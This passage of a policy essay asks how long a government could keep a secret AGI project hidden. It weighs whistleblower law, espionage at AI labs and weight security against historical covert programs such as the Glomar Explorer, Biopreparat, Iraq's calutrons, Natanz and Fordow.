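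Other employees object to military secrecy itself. In April more than 600 Google staff asked the company's chief executive to keep its models out of classified Pentagon work, as Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports. They argued that Google wouldn't be able to monitor how the Pentagon used the models. Google signed a deal anyway. The protesters were about a third of one percent of the workforce, so they had little leverage over the contract, but far fewer people could cause a secret project to fail.

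A few people have risked or given up a lot of money to speak freely. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill everyone (NDTV, September 2026).

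Companies have become stricter with staff who talk to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an AI safety organization. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes a member of Congress who saw them as whistleblowers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information but didn't disclose what they had shared, so outsiders can't tell which description is fairer. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the firings as evidence against self-regulation.

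Dismissals like these probably frighten some employees into silence and make others angry enough to talk. The threat of prison would presumably do more of both.

### Which protections would survive classification?

Whistleblowers at AI companies have patchy legal protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. California's SB 53 protects AI safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

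Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

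Moving the work into a classified project would weaken most of these protections. California can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. An engineer who became a civil servant could gain the protection of the federal act, unless the project belonged to an intelligence agency, which the act excludes. The act also doesn't protect anyone who gives classified information to a reporter.

The engineer could still complain to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or use set procedures to complain to the intelligence committees in Congress. Rules forbid retaliation against people who do this. But an agency can suspend the engineer's security clearance, which makes it impossible to do the job, and courts are very reluctant to overrule such decisions.

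The main weakness of these official channels is that they lead to people who may already know about the project and approve of it, in which case the complaint would go no further. Complaining to a hostile committee would be more useful, and there may soon be several. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that their incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

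Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state project set up a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints rather than just record them. A surrogate would speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous. She proposes this for safety, but it would also help keep the secret, because employees who can raise concerns internally have less reason to call a reporter. Anonymity might not last long in a team of 300, where colleagues would recognize whose argument it was.

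### Secret from voters, known to a rival

Secrecy laws are much better at stopping American citizens than foreign spies. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could currently take the American labs' algorithms and weights. He wants the core researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and to work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified information. He thinks a private company probably couldn't do this alone.

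RAND likewise found, in Hastings-Woodhouse's summary, that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. RAND ranks security on five levels, from the first, which keeps out hobbyists, to the fifth, which is meant to defend against intelligence agencies that can put 1,000 or more specialists on a target, recruit insiders at every level and tamper with hardware before it arrives. Nevo says an AI project would need the fifth level only against a highly capable adversary such as China. A state AGI project would almost certainly face such an adversary, at least once China found out about it.

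According to Nevo, nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that outsiders can't extract its secrets. Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. This reproduces some of the model's ability without copying its weights. Lawmakers from both parties are worried enough to have proposed federal guidance on the problem (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A secret project with no customers would be safe from this kind of copying.

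In the Gladstone study, Harris and Harris write that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or hackers inside them. Their evidence is mostly the judgment of anonymous insiders and former officials, which outsiders cannot check, and they want much heavier spending on security. The claim is plausible, but it does not prove that China has any particular secret.

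Prosecutors accused a former Google engineer, a Chinese citizen, of uploading more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and software to a personal account while secretly tied to two Chinese companies, according to Tweakers' *Ex-Google-werknemer is in de VS aangeklaagd voor spionage voor China*. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on suspicion of hiding a recorder found behind a television in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights or code.

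Excluding foreigners would not solve the problem. Harris and Harris report that China puts pressure on researchers through relatives at home, which is a good reason to look carefully at family ties. But David Greenglass and Theodore Hall, two of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, were both born in New York. A project that hired only native-born Americans would lose perhaps half of the best researchers and could still hire a spy.

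Harris and Harris point out that American intelligence agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but China's can. China may therefore sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest research than the US government does. A rival government could easily know more than voters about a secret state project, too. It needs only one good source, who can stay hidden for years, while voters need somebody to risk speaking publicly, an editor willing to print the story, and enough evidence to believe it.

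A rival government that learned of the project through spies would also have a strong reason not to reveal it, since an announcement could expose its source. Stalin's agents told him that the first atomic test was coming, and he kept it to himself. American officials who discovered the spying might stay quiet too, to protect their investigation or hide their own failure. The government could then be keeping the project secret from its own voters while its main rival was reading the project's reports.

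## What happened to other large secret programs?

The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from Germany partly through luck, so it alone is a poor basis for a forecast. Four later efforts show more about how long a state can hide the purpose of a large project: an American salvage ship, the Soviet biological weapons program, and uranium enrichment in Iraq and in Iran.

### A mining ship that didn't mine

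In March 1968 a Soviet submarine, the K-129, sank in the North Pacific with nuclear missiles and code machines on board. The Soviet navy couldn't find it, but American sensors had recorded the accident. In July 1969 the CIA set up a staff to raise the wreck, according to *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), which is named after the operation. The submarine lay more than three miles down, and nobody had yet salvaged a ship from deeper than 245 feet.

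The CIA needed a 618-foot lifting ship, which it couldn't hide. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* and say he would use it to mine manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the seabed. Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet* quotes a 1974 memo explaining the choice. Deep-sea mining was so new that outsiders had no real mining ship to compare it with. Hughes was also rich, secretive and so eccentric that reporters would print almost anything about him.

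Howard Hughes's companies were privately owned, so they didn't answer to stockholders or the SEC, as the CIA historian Robarge (2012) points out in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*. The press unknowingly helped the cover story when *New Scientist* reported that the Glomar Explorer could suck up 5,000 tons of ore a day.

The 179-foot claw that would grab the submarine was the only component that didn't fit the cover story of a mining ship, so the CIA hid it and let people look at the rest. Contractors assembled the claw inside a covered, submersible barge. One night, off an island near Los Angeles, the barge went under the ship and opened its roof, and the crew pulled the claw up through the bottom of the hull.

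The Soviets had two good chances to discover the mission to salvage their submarine K-129. Before it began, somebody left a note at their embassy in Washington about a plan to salvage a submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Soviet naval leaders thought of the K-129 but believed that nobody could lift anything from that depth. German physicists had made much the same mistake about the bomb. Then, in July 1974, two Soviet ships came to watch the *Glomar Explorer* at work. One of them, a tug, stayed for nearly two weeks and came within 200 yards. It left just as the crew was about to bring inside the part of the submarine that had not broken off during the lift.

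The CIA accidentally exposed the operation while trying to protect it. In June 1974 burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and a memo about the project seemed to be missing. The CIA told the FBI, the FBI told the local police, and the police told a man who claimed to speak for the burglars. Rumors spread, and on February 7, 1975, the *Los Angeles Times* printed a garbled version that put the submarine in the Atlantic. Robarge writes that the memo apparently never left the building. A security guard had found it and later destroyed it.

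The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded other journalists to hold the story of the agency's secret salvage mission, but the columnist Jack Anderson refused and broadcast it on March 18, 1975. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* dates Soviet awareness of the mission to late June. That is too late, because the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* to President Ford places a Soviet tug over the wreck from March 28. The Naval Institute says a Soviet attaché mentioned the salvage at a party in December 1974, but its source is an American admiral's recollection 36 years later.

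Ford canceled a second mission in June 1975. The secret had lasted more than five years, which was long enough for the first one.

### Biological weapons behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The next year it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to help develop them. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, plus five openly military ones. Outsiders could see many of these buildings and read some of the scientists' papers.

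Biopreparat even deceived some of the people it hired. In 1974 the defense ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists he could find. Its official work was on vaccines and crop protection, and he thought he would help Soviet microbiology catch up with the West. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he understood that the laboratory was for biological weapons only after it was running. Unlike the machine operators at Y-12, Pasechnik had a broad view of the science, but the civilian explanation still fooled him because it was also a good reason to build the same laboratory.

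According to a CIA assessment of Soviet work on new agents, the Soviets could, under this arrangement, limit themselves to research that might pass as defensive and still make enough agent for weapons within months of starting production. An inspector who arrived before production began might have found nothing that clearly broke the treaty.

Western governments got a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was believable because livestock get anthrax. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that American intelligence agencies concluded an accident at a military facility had caused the outbreak. They were right, but from the outbreak they learned about one military site and very little about the civilian network.

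Pasechnik defected to Britain in late 1989. He revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and provided more information. The British and American governments had kept Pasechnik's information mostly to themselves. The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first British publication to print his name, more than three years after he arrived.

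The Soviets were also wrong about American secrets. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to Congress by the researcher Milton Leitenberg, describes an FBI and Army operation that fed them false information from 1965. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, but a double agent kept telling Moscow that it continued in secret until officials in Washington found out and stopped him in 1971. Leitenberg thinks the deception may have encouraged the Soviets' own secret program.

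### Calutrons again, in Iraq

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by starting a secret program to enrich uranium, and from 1982 it concentrated on calutrons, the electromagnetic machines used at the Manhattan Project's Y-12 plant. Other countries had long since stopped using them for large-scale enrichment because they use so much electricity. Iraqi engineers read the large amount of material that the United States had declassified about how calutrons work.

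International inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared, as their rules required, and didn't go into the buildings where engineers were developing calutrons. Iraq built its first full-scale calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. From above, the plant looked like an industrial site with a large power supply. It had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a wider military zone. American aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for.

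Foreign governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb. In March 1990 British customs officers seized a Baghdad-bound shipment of electronic parts suitable for nuclear detonators. But people who watched Iraq's purchases were mostly looking for centrifuge parts. Centrifuges are the fast-spinning machines that modern enrichment plants use. Iraq could make much of a calutron from ordinary industrial goods.

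The program came to light because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. An Iraqi engineer who defected described the calutrons. Uranium traces on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha were reportedly further evidence of the program. On June 28, 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the program in July, about nine years after it began.

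Without the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq might have kept its nuclear weapons program secret for several more years, though it had made only small amounts of weakly enriched uranium before the war.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran secretly began working on centrifuges in 1985 and later bought designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. It tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran company that was outwardly a watchmaker. Around 2000 it began building a much larger plant near the town of Natanz, with two enormous halls that it later buried.

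In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group said that Natanz was the site of a secret plant for making nuclear fuel. That December an American research institute argued from commercial satellite pictures that the plant was for centrifuges, and international inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003. Some Western intelligence agencies probably already knew about the site and may have been the exiles' source.

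Under the rules Iran then followed, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a violation. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations. After Natanz was exposed, governments knew what the plant did but still disagreed about what the uranium was for. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, while enrichment continued openly.

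By about 2006, Iran was building its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain at a military base near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies followed the work without saying so publicly. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the inspectors about the plant, apparently because it had learned that others knew. The three countries' leaders announced it four days later. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Its size was therefore better evidence of its purpose than the size of Natanz, which was big enough for either use.

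Both plants are also relevant to the argument that rivals would sabotage an AGI project if they discovered it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2009, and American aircraft bombed both sites in June 2025. The bombing came nearly 23 years after the exiles' announcement, so an attack can come long after discovery.

### What gave the purpose away?

| Program | What outsiders could see | Cover | Who was deceived | Time hidden | What ended it |
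|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Glomar Explorer* | A huge ship | Deep-sea mining | Soviet navy, press, mining companies | About 5½ years | Hunt for a missing memo, then the press |
| Biopreparat | Institutes and drug plants | Vaccines and crop protection | Western governments, some of its own scientists | About 16 years | A defector |
| Iraq's calutrons | Industrial buildings | Ordinary industry | Inspectors, foreign intelligence | About 9 years | Defeat, a defector and inspectors |
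| Natanz | A large building site | A front company | Inspectors, the public | About 2 years from the start of construction | An exile group |
| Fordow | Tunnels at a military base | Ordinary military work | Inspectors, the public | About 3 years | Foreign intelligence |

Observers could rarely tell a site's purpose from its buildings alone. Satellite pictures of Natanz were useful once somebody had said where to look. American planners had seen the site at Tarmiya well enough to bomb it but didn't know what it made. Iraq's purchases showed that it wanted nuclear weapons but not which enrichment method it had chosen.

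People revealed more about these programs than other sources did. Defectors were decisive in exposing Biopreparat and important in Iraq, and the exiles who exposed Natanz must have had help from a human source or a foreign agency. The *Glomar Explorer* is a partial exception because its exposure began with a burglary, though the story then spread by word of mouth.

Intercepted communications hardly appear in these accounts. Their absence is weak evidence of how useful they were, because governments hide which messages they can read for as long as possible. A defector's story can come out once he is safe, so published histories probably overstate the role of defectors.

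A real civilian industry with similar buildings and people seems to have helped Biopreparat most. The Soviet Union needed vaccines, and nobody could tell from overhead whether a building's fermenters made vaccines or weapons. The *Glomar Explorer* had almost no civilian counterpart, which suited the CIA because nobody knew what a deep-sea mining ship should look like. The cover story worried real mining companies, which feared that Hughes would beat them to the seabed. WWNO's *The Trojan Seahorse* (2025) credits the operation with accidentally starting the deep-sea mining industry.

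Five sites and programs are too few to show that a secret lasts longer when it has a civilian counterpart. Iraq hid its calutrons for nine years even though they had no civilian use on that scale. The Soviet Union was also a closed country whose scientists could rarely travel, which may explain how long Biopreparat stayed secret just as well as its cover does.

### Secrets missing from the record

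Nobody can say what fraction of covert weapons programs other countries discovered, because the undiscovered ones can't be counted. Estimates based on known programs also understate how long secrets last.

A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 100 secret programs all began ten years ago, and each one still hidden has a 10 percent chance of being discovered every year. By now about 65 would have come out and 35 would still be secret. A historian who looked only at the 65 would find that discovery took between four and five years on average, but the average for all 100, once the rest had come out, would be about ten years.

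Governments have also wrongly believed that secret programs were still running. Iraq had largely abandoned its banned weapons programs by 2003, when the United States invaded partly because it believed they continued. Moscow wrongly believed that the United States had kept its biological weapons program, partly because the FBI fed it false information. Analysts who have missed one secret program may overcorrect and see another where none exists.

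Some details of secret programs stay secret even after the programs are exposed. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) reports that the CIA acknowledged having about 128,000 files on the *Glomar Explorer* and that most remain closed. Historians still don't know exactly what the ship brought up. A federal court noted in 1981 that the CIA might be hiding something important, or might only be concealing that it had no secrets left.

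Accounts of the Soviet biological weapons program rely on people who left it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws heavily on former Biopreparat scientists, who weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top. Much less is known about the military institutes, which produced no comparable defectors. Biopreparat may look like the center of the program partly because its former scientists described their work.

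The detection times in the table, whose median is about five and a half years, also depend on the starting date chosen. If Natanz is counted from 1985, when Iran began its secret centrifuge work, instead of from the start of construction, its time rises from two years to 17 and the median rises to nine. The times mostly measure how long programs stayed secret from the public, and foreign intelligence agencies clearly knew about Fordow well before 2009. A state worried about its rivals should expect less time before detection than the table suggests.

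### Which features do AI data centers share?

Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but in 2003 the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. An AI project leaves no comparable trace, because its staff can delete the weights and the chips used for training look the same as before.

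Baker and colleagues suggest an artificial substitute, in which security features built into AI chips would log the chips' activity. Inspectors could check the logs against what a country had declared. The technology still has unsolved problems, and countries might have to replace many existing chips. A government with a secret project would also have a strong reason to use chips without these features.

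Inspection rights would not be enough, since inspectors visited Tuwaitha for years without finding the calutrons. Countries may also hesitate to use the rights they have. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member country can't refuse a short-notice inspection of any site on its territory, but Scher notes that no government has ever asked for one. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors at all. AI currently has none either, and a secret AI project would have an even larger civilian industry to hide in.

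In that respect, Biopreparat is the closest of these programs to a hidden AGI project. Its staff worked in believable civilian buildings on research with real civilian uses, and outsiders badly underestimated its scale. But an American engineer can resign and call a reporter, without having to flee abroad to tell anyone as a Soviet scientist did. For more closed countries, Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He also suggests copying the SEC's reward program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

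A secret AI project's main advantage over these programs is speed. Biopreparat and the Iraqi program had to stay hidden for many years to be useful, because their staff had to build specialized plants and slowly learn to run them. A government that took over existing data centers might need only a year or two. All five secrets in the table lasted about that long. In the invented example, a program has an 81 percent chance of staying hidden for two years and a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten.

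A government that first had to build its own data centers and power plants would lose much of that advantage. If it wanted to use the system quietly, it would also have to keep the secret after reaching AGI, which would allow more time for a leak.
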